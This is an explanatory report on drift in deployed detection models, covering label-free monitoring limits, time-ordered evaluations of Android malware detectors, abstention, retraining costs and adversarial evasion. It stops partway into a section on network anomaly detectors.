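# Drift and adversarial adaptation in deployed detection models, and requiring systems to report when they become less reliable

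## What drift is and why a failing detector can look healthy

A detection model, or detector, decides whether an input belongs to a class someone wants to find. Antivirus companies use detectors to find malware, hospitals to identify patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), banks to stop fraudulent payments, and AI companies to catch people misusing their language models. A detector learns from past examples and tends to lose accuracy when new inputs stop resembling them. Engineers call this change in the inputs drift. Drift is often unintentional, because software, patients and habits change on their own. But sometimes the people a detector is meant to catch learn what it lets through and adjust.

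Regulators can require a system or its provider to warn users when its outputs become less reliable, and a few fields already have such a duty. The warning depends on someone being able to notice the decline, which is hard with detectors because much of the evidence of failure is in inputs that nobody looks at.

### From training to service

Developers begin with inputs that have been labeled with the correct answer. For a malware detector, these are old files that analysts have found to be harmless or malicious. Training adjusts the model until it gives malicious files high scores and harmless files low ones. The developers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files.

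A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files it flags. Developers measure both on labelled files kept out of training, then deploy the detector, usually with the model and threshold fixed until the next update. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) points out that such measurements hold for new data only while the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

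### What can change

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. P(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, P(y) how common each answer is, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate a change in each with a filter that picks out property news for someone looking for a flat:

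- **Input shift, a change in P(x).** The news site gets a new editor and the writing style changes. Articles about homes remain relevant to this reader and articles about holiday houses remain irrelevant.
- **A change in how common the target is, P(y).** A crisis brings more articles about homes and fewer about holiday houses, in the same style and for the same reader.
- **Concept drift, a change in P(y|x).** The reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday. The same articles keep arriving, but the relevant ones are now irrelevant and the other way round.

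In practice, these changes occur together. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so when malware becomes rarer but is otherwise unchanged, P(x) and P(y|x) both shift a little. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, because each is measured within one class of file, but a smaller share of alerts are real.

Drift terminology is not standardized. Many authors use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), calling a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists other competing terms, such as "concept shift" and "conditional shift". This report uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(y|x).

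Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one state immediately replaces another, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021), a report from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, a software company's research group, describes how the accuracy of the grocery service Instacart's model for predicting what shops had in stock fell from 93% to 61% when shoppers began stockpiling in the COVID-19 pandemic. In gradual drift, the old and new states coexist for a while before the new one takes over, as when a reader keeps returning to an old interest before dropping it. When a single state changes smoothly, as with a sensor that wears out, the drift is called incremental. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as happens with seasons and fashions. A single odd input is an outlier and doesn't require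 the model to adapt.

### A million files a day

Suppose an antivirus service scans a million files a day, of which 10,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces 18,900 alerts, of which 9,000 are correct and 9,900 are false alarms, and it misses 1,000 malicious files. Then malware authors change how they package their programs, and the detection rate drops to 60%. The harmless files haven't changed, so there are still 9,900 false alarms. Total alerts fall to 15,900, and misses rise to 4,000.

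| | Normal day | Detector fails | Malware becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,700 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Real alerts | 9,000 | 6,000 | 6,030 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,933 |
| All alerts | 18,900 | 15,900 | 15,963 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 47.6% | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| Missed malicious files | 1,000 | 4,000 | 670 |

On the day the detector fails, the people who review its alerts have 3,000 fewer files to open. They examine only the files it flags and not the other 984,100, because the detector exists to spare them that work. The 4,000 misses go unnoticed until one does damage and someone traces the damage back to it. Even overall accuracy, if anyone could compute it, would fall only from 98.9% to 98.6% while the misses quadrupled.

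A drop in the share of alerts that turn out to be real is only weak evidence that a detector is failing. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the detector were as good as ever but malware had become rarer, at 6,700 malicious files a day. The analyst would see almost the same number of alerts, and almost the same share of real ones, as with the failing detector. To tell whether malware has become rarer or the detector is missing more of it, the analyst needs labels for some of the unflagged files, for instance from audits of a random sample.

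### Monitors that watch errors

A drift monitor is a statistical test that compares recent inputs, outputs or errors with a baseline, the record of normal inputs or normal performance, and raises an alarm when they differ. The most direct kind counts errors. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), proposed the Drift Detection Method, which still serves as a reference point. After i labelled examples the model has an error rate pᵢ, with standard deviation

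sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).

As long as nothing changes, the error rate should fall or settle. The method therefore records the values of pᵢ and sᵢ when their sum is lowest, as p_min and s_min. It enters a warning state when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. It then retrains the model from scratch on the examples that arrived since the warning. On an artificial dataset in which the correct answers flip halfway, a neural network ended with an error rate of 48.9% without the method and 1.9% with it.

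The method would work very well on the million files if every file had a label. After one normal day, the error rate would be 1.09%. When the detection rate drops, the error rate among new files rises to 1.39%, and the running rate would cross the drift level after about 75,000 more files, less than two hours into the bad day.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids averaging over the whole past. As Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe it, the method keeps a window W of recent results and compares the mean error in an older part with the mean error in a newer part. It signals drift when the two means differ by more than

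ε = √((1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ)),

where m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, |W| is the length of the whole window and δ sets how much risk of a false alarm the operator accepts. Longer stretches of data make ε smaller, so a small rise in error needs more evidence than a large one.

Both methods measure what an operator wants to know, but they need the label soon after each prediction. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption unrealistic, though most published drift detectors make it. In payment fraud, labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, once customers have disputed charges and investigators have finished, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). In consumer credit the wait is one to three years. Some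 labels never arrive. When a bank refuses a loan because its model predicts default, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid, as Cloudera Fast Forward Labs observe. If labels in the million-file example took as long as fraud labels, the failing detector would let through between 90,000 and 540,000 additional malicious files before the first relevant label arrived.

Buying labels is possible but expensive. The Cloudera report quotes a 2017 estimate that, for a hate-speech detector on Twitter, labelling 0.5% of 500 million daily tweets would cost $50,000 a day and keep 350 people busy.

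### Monitors that compare distributions

Because labels are late or missing, many operators compare the new inputs, or the detector's scores, with a baseline and leave correctness aside. One common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Let F₀(v) be the share of baseline values at or below v, and F₁(v) the same share among recent values. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

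D = sup over v of |F₀(v) − F₁(v)|.

D runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. The test raises an alarm when D exceeds what chance would produce. For two samples of n values each, Khan and Sadaoui give the limit as √(−ln α / n), with α usually 0.05.

Credit scoring favours the population stability index. The analyst sorts the values into bins, often ten, and compares the share pᵢ of baseline values in bin i with the share qᵢ of recent values:

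PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The index is zero when all shares agree, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift. That threshold is not tied to accuracy, and with little data the index can exceed it when nothing has drifted. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300 or more. Chance explains most of this, since ten bins and 50 records produce an index of around 0.18 for each feature even without drift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. Maximum mean discrepancy, another monitor in the same experiments, gave about as few false alarms but also missed nearly every change that Singh introduced on purpose, so a low false-alarm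 rate alone is little evidence that a monitor works.

Whether monitoring catches the failing malware detector depends heavily on the choice of measure. Only the malicious files have changed, and they make up 1% of the total, so even a complete change in them can't produce a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above 0.01 in any feature or score. At the detector's threshold the distance is 0.003, which is the drop in the share of files flagged. A test comparing two full days of a million files each has a limit of about 0.0017, so it raises an alarm. But at that volume, trivial differences would also raise one, such as the different mix of files at a weekend. Solozobov describes deployed supply-chain models for which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in operation. A test on samples of 1,000 files has a limit of about 0.055 and raises no alarm.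 The population stability index raises none at any volume. Even if all the malware moved from one of ten equally full bins to another, the index would reach only 0.002, a hundredth of the usual alarm level.

### The limit on monitoring without labels

More data and sharper tests can help detect a small change in the inputs, but not pure concept drift, where P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not.

A detector could receive the same million files, and give each one the same score, in two worlds where different files are malicious. In world A, it flags 18,900 files, including 9,000 of the 10,000 malicious ones, so its detection rate is 90%. In world B, it flags the same 18,900 files, but 3,000 of the flagged malicious files have become harmless and 3,000 unflagged files have become malicious, so its detection rate is 60%. This can happen without any change to the files themselves. For example, a program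 that fetches its instructions from a web address becomes malicious when criminals take over the address, and stops being malicious when the police seize it.

A monitor without labels computes its reading from the files, or from scores and confidence values that the model computed from the files, so the same files produce the same reading in both worlds. The argument also holds if the files are random draws. When P(x) is the same in both worlds, the reading has the same probability distribution in both, so the chance of an alarm in the bad world equals the chance of a false alarm in the good one. A monitor tuned to give false alarms 5% of the time will therefore detect this failure only 5% of the time. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer,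 2023) explains the underlying point in terms of dependence. Input shift means that inputs depend on time, which a monitor can test using only the inputs and their timestamps. Concept drift means that labels depend on time even after accounting for the inputs, so testing for it requires labels.

In an experiment on 1.37 million loans, Solozobov changed the recorded outcomes but not the loan data, and none of the label-free measures changed at all. The experiment's design guaranteed this result, so it confirms that the software works but doesn't strengthen the proof.

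Garg and colleagues extend the limit to cases where the inputs change. They prove that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine a model's new accuracy only if some assumption about the kind of change determines P(y|x). For example, if suspicious-looking files become more frequent, malware may have become more common while each class of file looks the same as before. Alternatively, the mix of files may have changed while a file of a given appearance is exactly as likely to be malicious as before. Both explanations can fit the same inputs but imply different error rates, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues still offer a practical estimator, based on the share of inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Across their tests, it came two to four times closer to the true accuracy than earlier methods. They acknowledge that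 it must fail under some shifts, so anyone who uses it is making an assumption about the kind of change.

### Input alarms without harm

The opposite mistake is to raise an alarm when the detector is fine. Let r(x) be the probability that the detector is wrong about an input x. The overall error rate is the sum of P(x)·r(x) over all inputs. While P(y|x) stays the same, this rate can change only if inputs that the detector is more likely to get wrong become more or less common. A shift among inputs that the detector handles equally well does not change it.

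Suppose software companies switch to a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, and its share of the million files rises from 1% to 30%. If the detector is as accurate on these files as on others, there are still 18,900 alerts and 1,000 misses. Yet the population stability index for this feature, with one bin for the new compiler and one for all others, is about 1.09, more than five times the alarm level. The change that quadrupled the misses could score at most 0.002 across ten equal bins. An input alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but it doesn't measure error, and a higher score doesn't mean the detector's performance has fallen further.

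*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticised label-free monitors for ignoring the classifier and so reacting to any change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) still counts false alarms on harmless shifts among the weaknesses of such monitors. Newer work tries to target harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as an excessive rise in expected loss above its normal level, however far the inputs have moved.

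Monitors have become somewhat better at telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tables of data, changed an input-shift alarm so that it also required a drop in the model's confidence. The rate at which the monitor stayed silent on harmless shifts rose from 0.50 to 0.83 on average, while its detection of harmful shifts fell from 0.80 to 0.77. But confidence is still a function of the input, and it doesn't drop when a model is confidently wrong. Abstention, where a model withholds its decision on inputs that score as too unfamiliar or too uncertain, has the same weakness.

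Concept drift, a change in P(y|x), can also occur without raising a detector's error. If files of a kind that the detector already flags become even more likely to be malicious, P(y|x) has changed and the detector's performance has improved. The Cloudera report is therefore wrong that a change in P(y|x) always lowers performance.

### Drift that someone intends

A new compiler or an ageing sensor may push inputs either towards a detector's weak spots or away from them, and one update may fix the problem. In adversarial adaptation, people change the inputs on purpose to escape detection, so the inputs tend to move towards the weak spots. Spammers, for example, try new wordings and keep the ones that reach the inbox. In terms of the sum above, they look for inputs where r(x) is high and move their traffic there. Retraining closes the gap they were using and gives them a reason to search for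 another.

Label-free monitors are also likely to miss this kind of adaptation. Attackers control only their own inputs, which are often a tiny share of the total, and they benefit from making those inputs resemble the harmless majority. When malware copies the appearance of a popular program, P(x) hardly changes, but files with that appearance are no longer almost certainly safe. This is close to a pure change in P(y|x), which no label-free monitor can detect. If a system keeps learning from the data it receives, attackers can also poison it by feeding it inputs that shift what it classifies as normal.

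## Android malware detectors tested in time order

Android apps are well suited to measuring how fast a detector loses accuracy because AndroZoo, a public archive maintained at the University of Luxembourg, holds millions of dated apps. Researchers can train a detector on one year's apps and test it on those of later years. Many papers did not do this, and they reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested three published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 under conditions closer to real use. Over two years, the best of the three had an average F1 of 0.64 and the worst 0.32.

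### How shuffled tests inflate scores

Researchers usually tested Android malware detectors with tenfold cross-validation. They shuffled their apps, split them into ten parts, and tested on each part after training on the other nine. Shuffling allows a detector to be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, and a shuffled training set probably contains at least one member of every family in the test set. A deployed detector has no training examples from families that appear after it was trained.

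Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three constraints:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, harmless and malicious apps come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use functions that Android added recently.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches the share in the wild. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the team settled on an average of 10%.

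The third constraint matters because of how F1 works. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is another name for the detection rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The detector in the million-file example catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.62 when 1% of the files in the test set are malicious, 0.90 when 10% are, and 0.95 when 90% are. A program that flags every file would also score 0.95 on the test set with 90% malware.

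The MaMaDroid paper, which introduced one of the three detectors, reported its score of 0.99 on data with 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues approximated that setting with 90% malware and got 0.97 on shuffled apps. Testing in time order lowered the score only to 0.96, which is hardly better than flagging every app would score. With 10% malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.83 on shuffled apps and 0.32 in time order, a loss that the unrealistically high share of malware in the earlier test had almost entirely hidden.

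### Two to four years without an update

Pendlebury and colleagues trained three Android malware detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from every month of 2015 and 2016 without retraining. Drebin records which permissions, functions and web addresses an app contains and separates malware from benign apps with a linear boundary. MaMaDroid models the calls between functions as a chain of probabilities and passes the result to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The third, which later papers call DeepDrebin, is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

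To sum up 24 monthly scores they introduced the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT, so AUT shows average performance but not whether performance is improving or declining.

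| | Drebin | MaMaDroid | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, shuffled apps | 0.91 | 0.83 | similar to Drebin |
| F1, time order (AUT) | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Precision, time order (AUT) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Detection rate, time order (AUT) | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 965 | 274 | 968 |
| Malicious apps missed | 3,851 | 5,689 | 3,291 |

Most of the errors were missed malware. About three in four of MaMaDroid's alerts were correct, but it missed about four in five malicious apps. The published scores also ranked the detectors in the wrong order. MaMaDroid had the highest published score but the lowest score when tested in time order, perhaps because the relations between functions that it learns go out of date quickly.

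In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested Drebin and the neural network DeepDrebin for four years after training, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. When the apps were shuffled, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. In time order, the AUT over 48 months was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. From the first year to the fourth, Drebin scored 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and DeepDrebin scored 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37. DeepDrebin's advantage in the 2018 paper therefore came from testing over two years.

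For both detectors, the detection rate fell during the first two years while precision held steady. Precision dropped clearly only after that, so someone who judged either detector by its alerts would have had little reason to worry until the third year.

The rate of decline varies by platform and file format. Kan and colleagues also tested a detector for Windows programs, which had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files, which had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, though ten weeks may be too short for drift to show.

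### Lucky years and convenient data

The results of a test in time order still depend on which years the researchers choose. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) call this temporal luck in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They used a dataset of 259,230 apps, with the same size and dates as the one Kan and colleagues used. They trained five detectors on a single year and tested them on the next, then moved both years forward. One of the five was MalScan, which analyses the graph of calls between an app's functions.

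| Trained on → tested on | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 → 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015 → 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016 → 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017 → 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mean AUT | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

MalScan was the best of these three detectors in 2018 but the worst in every other year, so a paper that tested only on 2018 could have presented it as the best. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several starting years. Their results also give reason for caution about the four-year decline that Kan and colleagues found, because all four annual scores come from training on a single year, 2014.

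The choice of dataset can matter even more. All five detectors did better on another dataset from the same years that also meets all three constraints, with Drebin's mean AUT at 0.88 instead of 0.72. Chow and colleagues traced part of the gap to the apps' sources. The harmless apps in the easier dataset came from Google Play and most of the malware came from a separate malware archive, so a detector could do well by recognising an app's source.

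In a separate experiment, Drebin was trained on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. It scored 0.90 on test data with the same split, but 0.08 when the harmless apps came from the other stores and the malware from Google Play. Even without that swap, Drebin's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.27 when it was trained on Google Play apps and tested on apps from other stores. A detector can therefore lose most of its performance when it is moved to a new market, even if no time has passed.

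Labels are another source of error. Most of these studies use VirusTotal, a service that scans apps with many antivirus programs. They label an app as malware if at least a set number of programs flag it, and discard apps that only a few flag. The easier dataset required 15 detections and the harder one required four. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the easier dataset with a minimum of two detections and retested HCC, the best detector on the original version. Its AUT over the whole test period was 0.77, compared with 0.84 on the original, and its AUT over the last 18 months was 0.68, also compared with 0.84. Excluding apps with few detections had removed much of the malware that detectors find hard, which also removed some of the drift.

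These tests measure the total loss of accuracy without separating deliberate evasion from ordinary change. In the harder dataset, new malware families steadily replaced old ones, while the easier dataset showed no clear trend. The evidence that accuracy falls is strong, but no single rate of decline applies to Android malware in general. Lorenzo Cavallaro co-wrote both versions of *TESSERACT* and *Beyond the TESSERACT*, so these results come from overlapping teams.

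### Withholding a decision

If a detector becomes unreliable on some apps first, it could abstain on those and keep classifying the rest. Transcend and its successor, Transcendent (2022), do this with conformal prediction, which compares each new case with past cases whose answers are known. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) describes Transcendent and tests several versions of it.

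The system first computes a nonconformity score, which is higher the less an app resembles the class that the detector assigned to it. For a detector with a linear boundary, the score can depend on how close the app lies to that boundary. For DeepDrebin, Kan and colleagues derived it from the network's output probabilities. The system then compares the score with those of calibration apps, which are labelled apps of the same class that the developers kept out of training. If k of n calibration apps score at least as high as the new one, the usual conformal formula gives

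p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

The added ones count the new app itself as a member of the group.

Suppose a detector classifies a new app as harmless, and 3 of 200 harmless calibration apps look at least as strange. Then p = 4/201, or about 0.02. If the threshold for harmless verdicts is 0.05, the system withholds the decision and quarantines the app for an analyst. If 30 calibration apps had looked at least as strange, p would have been 31/201, or about 0.15, and the verdict would have stood. Malware verdicts have their own calibration apps and threshold. Transcendent's developers chose both thresholds on labelled data to maximize F1 on the decisions the system keeps, while withholding fewer than 15% of all decisions.

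A harmless app from the same distribution as the 200 calibration apps is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when they are ranked together by strangeness. Only the ten strangest places give a p-value below 0.05, so the system withholds its verdict on about 5% of such apps (10/201). A much higher rate suggests that the apps have changed. But the p-value depends only on an app's features, so malware that closely imitates a common harmless app still gets a high p-value, and the system keeps its wrong verdict.

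In the four-year test by Kan and colleagues, Transcendent raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.54 and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.61. It did so by quarantining 29,391 apps for Drebin (about one in seven) and 35,127 for DeepDrebin (about one in six). Both *TESSERACT* papers quote an estimate that an average company can examine 80 apps a day. At that rate, clearing Drebin's quarantine alone would take about a year.

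Withholding decisions can also make a detector perform worse on the apps it still classifies. When Pendlebury and colleagues applied an earlier rejection rule to MaMaDroid, the rule withheld decisions on 3,595 apps, and F1 on the rest fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

### Whether confidence still ranks errors after drift

Abstention works only if a detector's uncertainty is higher on the apps it gets wrong. Herzog and colleagues built a test framework, AURORA, to check whether that remains true as apps change, and whether the share of apps the detector abstains on stays near its target.

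The framework sorts each month's predictions from most to least confident, then computes the error rate for the first prediction, the first two, and so on through the whole list. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a detector makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong one is its least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, with an average of 0.06. If the wrong one is its most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with an average of 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but abstaining on the least confident predictions can lower the error rate only in the first. Herzog and colleagues' main score is this area minus the area for a perfect ordering of the same predictions, and lower scores are better.

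The study trained ten detectors on 67,953 apps from 2021, ran them on apps from 2022 to 2024, and reported results for the last 30 months. It also tested four versions of Transcendent, built on Drebin and DeepDrebin. Two detectors had two alternative measures of confidence, which brought the total to 16 combinations. Every month, each system classified the new apps, received labels for 400 of the apps it was least certain about, and updated its model.

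Even with monthly updates, the best detector, DRMD, had an average F1 of only 0.435, and every system's F1 fell by 0.008 to 0.016 a month. DeepDrebin's confidence scores ranked errors best. For every system, the 400 least certain predictions in a month contained at most 31% of that month's errors, compared with about 12% for 400 chosen at random. An analyst who reviewed all 400 would therefore have missed more than two thirds of the errors.

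Some systems were most often wrong where they were most confident. CADE bases its confidence on how close an app lies to the centre of its class. Among the 1% of apps it placed closest to a centre, 16.8% of its verdicts were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1% for all apps. This would be expected if much of the malware that gets through looks like ordinary software, although the experiment doesn't show whether the malware writers intended that.

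The ranking also got worse over time in 13 of the 16 combinations. Herzog and colleagues measured the probability that a wrong verdict gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. For one version of HCC, this probability fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six. The ranking can get worse even while the detector appears to improve. On an older dataset with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose while the probability fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

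To simulate abstention, they set a threshold each month that would have withheld an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. F1 on the remaining apps fell in nine of the 16 combinations, because the systems withheld a larger share of correct malware detections than of errors. The effect on HCC depended on the measure of confidence. Withholding apps by output probability lowered its F1 from 0.39 to 0.26, while a score based on comparison with similar training apps raised it to 0.43, even though that score was worse overall at distinguishing errors from correct verdicts. Analysts may still find withheld malware in quarantine, so a lower F1 on the remaining apps doesn't mean that the malware escaped.

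The share of withheld apps also differed from the target. The target averaged 11.7% of arrivals, while actual averages ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%. This share is the only measure in AURORA that an operator can track without labels, but it can mislead as a signal of reliability. Thirteen combinations withheld too few apps on average, and in 12 of those the shortfall grew while F1 declined. An operator would have seen fewer apps in quarantine than planned and could have taken that as a sign that the detector was working well.

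One objection to AURORA is that it mostly confirms earlier findings. Pendlebury and colleagues had already reported a case in which abstention lowered F1, and Herzog and colleagues themselves cite earlier evidence that uncertainty estimates deteriorate when data shift. AURORA adds a comparison of many detectors over 30 months of continuous change, including how fast the ranking decays.

The study also tested four versions of Transcendent, the best-known abstention system for malware. They did better than most other systems, raising F1 by 0.06 to 0.07 on the apps left after abstention. But their ranking of errors worsened faster than that of the detectors they were built on. In one version built on DeepDrebin, the probability of ranking a wrong verdict as less certain than a correct one fell from 0.71 to 0.61, compared with a fall from 0.72 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin alone.

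However, Herzog and colleagues tested Transcendent's p-values without its method of choosing thresholds, which needs representative labels. They argue that an operator who labels only the least certain apps each month doesn't have such labels. That fairly describes many deployments, but the test doesn't show how the complete system would have performed. The steady loss of F1 is also specific to the new dataset. On three older ones, F1 stayed roughly flat or rose for most of the methods they tried, which again shows how much such results depend on the choice of apps.

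### What it costs to keep a detector current

The easiest repair, changing the mix of training data, needs no new labels. Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50%, which moved its decision boundary and raised its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53. But the number of harmless apps flagged by mistake rose from 274 to 4,160, so the change mostly replaced missed malware with false alarms.

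Retraining on recent apps helps more, but someone has to label them. In active learning, the system chooses which apps to send to analysts, usually those it is least certain about, and then retrains with their answers. Kan and colleagues compared several monthly labelling budgets over four years:

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Drebin, AUT of F1 | DeepDrebin, AUT of F1 |
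|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.794 | 0.819 |

Labelling 1% of the apps brought almost half the improvement of labelling all of them. At 80 apps a day, labelling 1% takes 25 days of work spread over four years, while labelling every app takes almost seven years of work. Going from 25% to all of the apps requires another 151,135 labels and raises the detector's score by about 0.03.

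These figures are probably optimistic, because the experiment supplied correct labels immediately. In practice, antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, according to earlier research that both *TESSERACT* papers cite. Active learning also depends on the same uncertainty ranking that AURORA found inadequate. If the apps the detector is least certain about contain less than a third of its errors, analysts spend much of their time on apps it had classified correctly, and the apps it misclassified with confidence are never added to the training data with correct labels.

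Operators must also decide when to retrain. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared models that were never retrained, retrained at regular intervals, or retrained only when a drift monitor raised an alarm. They ran 400 experiments with four types of model, 20 combinations of malware families and three monitors that don't need labels. Their new monitor draws a boundary around most of the data and tracks the ratio of files outside it to files inside. The second groups successive batches of files into clusters and checks whether the clusters have become more or less distinct. The third is maximum mean discrepancy, which missed nearly every change in Singh's census experiments.

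Detectors retrained after an alarm were far more accurate than those never retrained and only slightly less accurate than those retrained on a schedule, with far fewer retrainings. The new monitor generally did best, but even maximum mean discrepancy kept accuracy close to what scheduled retraining achieved. This suggests that a loss of accuracy in these data usually came with a visible change in the files. But an operator who retrains only on alarms would miss pure concept drift, which no monitor can detect without labels. Retraining on a fixed schedule handles this if someone labels the new malware. The monitor saves computing time, but every retraining still needs labelled examples, which are the larger burden in the *TESSERACT* experiments.

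### Adapting to drift and resisting attack

A detector that keeps up with new malware may still be easy to fool on purpose. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested this on AdvDA, a detector for Windows malware. AdvDA trains on many labelled older files and a few labelled new ones, and learns features that look alike in both groups, so that what it learned from the old files carries over to the new. Its developers had tested it only on malware that nobody had altered to defeat it.

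Li and colleagues tried two kinds of attack on AdvDA over five monthly updates. The first, which succeeded every time, assumes an attacker who has full access to the model and changes the numbers that represent a file without having to produce a working program. The second, which succeeded in 13% of cases, assumes an attacker who can only query the detector for scores and must keep the malware working. The first result is a worst case and the second is closer to what a malware author could do, so AdvDA was less exposed in practice than the 100% figure suggests.

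The team then continued training AdvDA on files altered by each attack. The best defences cut the success rates to 3.2% for the attacker with full access and 5.1% for the attacker limited to queries. But training against one attack gave no useful protection against the other.

Defending against the attacker with full access required altering the older training files as well as the new ones. Altering only the new files was enough against the attacker limited to queries, and the detector still caught about as much unaltered malware as before. Altering the old files too lowered this attacker's success rate only slightly further, to 3.2%, but it reduced detection of unaltered malware by 32% to 44% and made training take almost 77 times as long.

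These results show that regular updates can keep a detector accurate on new malware while leaving it open to deliberate evasion, and that an operator has to anticipate the kind of attack to train against it. They cover only one detector and two attacks, so other adaptive detectors may not share this weakness. Attackers can also evade drift monitors by keeping their changes too small to trigger an alarm.

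## Network anomaly detectors and attackers who stay within the baseline

A network anomaly detector needs only examples of ordinary traffic, whereas malware detectors learn from labelled examples of harmless and malicious files. It builds a baseline from ordinary traffic and flags whatever departs from that baseline by more than a set amount, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But an attacker can get past it by making an attack resemble ordinary traffic, or by gradually changing the traffic from which the detector learns.

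### How a detector learns normal traffic

One of the simplest designs is the centroid detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2010) analyse in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. It turns each input into a list of numbers, which places the input as a point in space. For a web request, the numbers can record how often each sequence of three bytes occurs. The detector averages n past points to find a centre c, then measures how far a new point x lies from it:

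f(x) = ‖x − c‖, where c = (1/n) · Σᵢ xᵢ.

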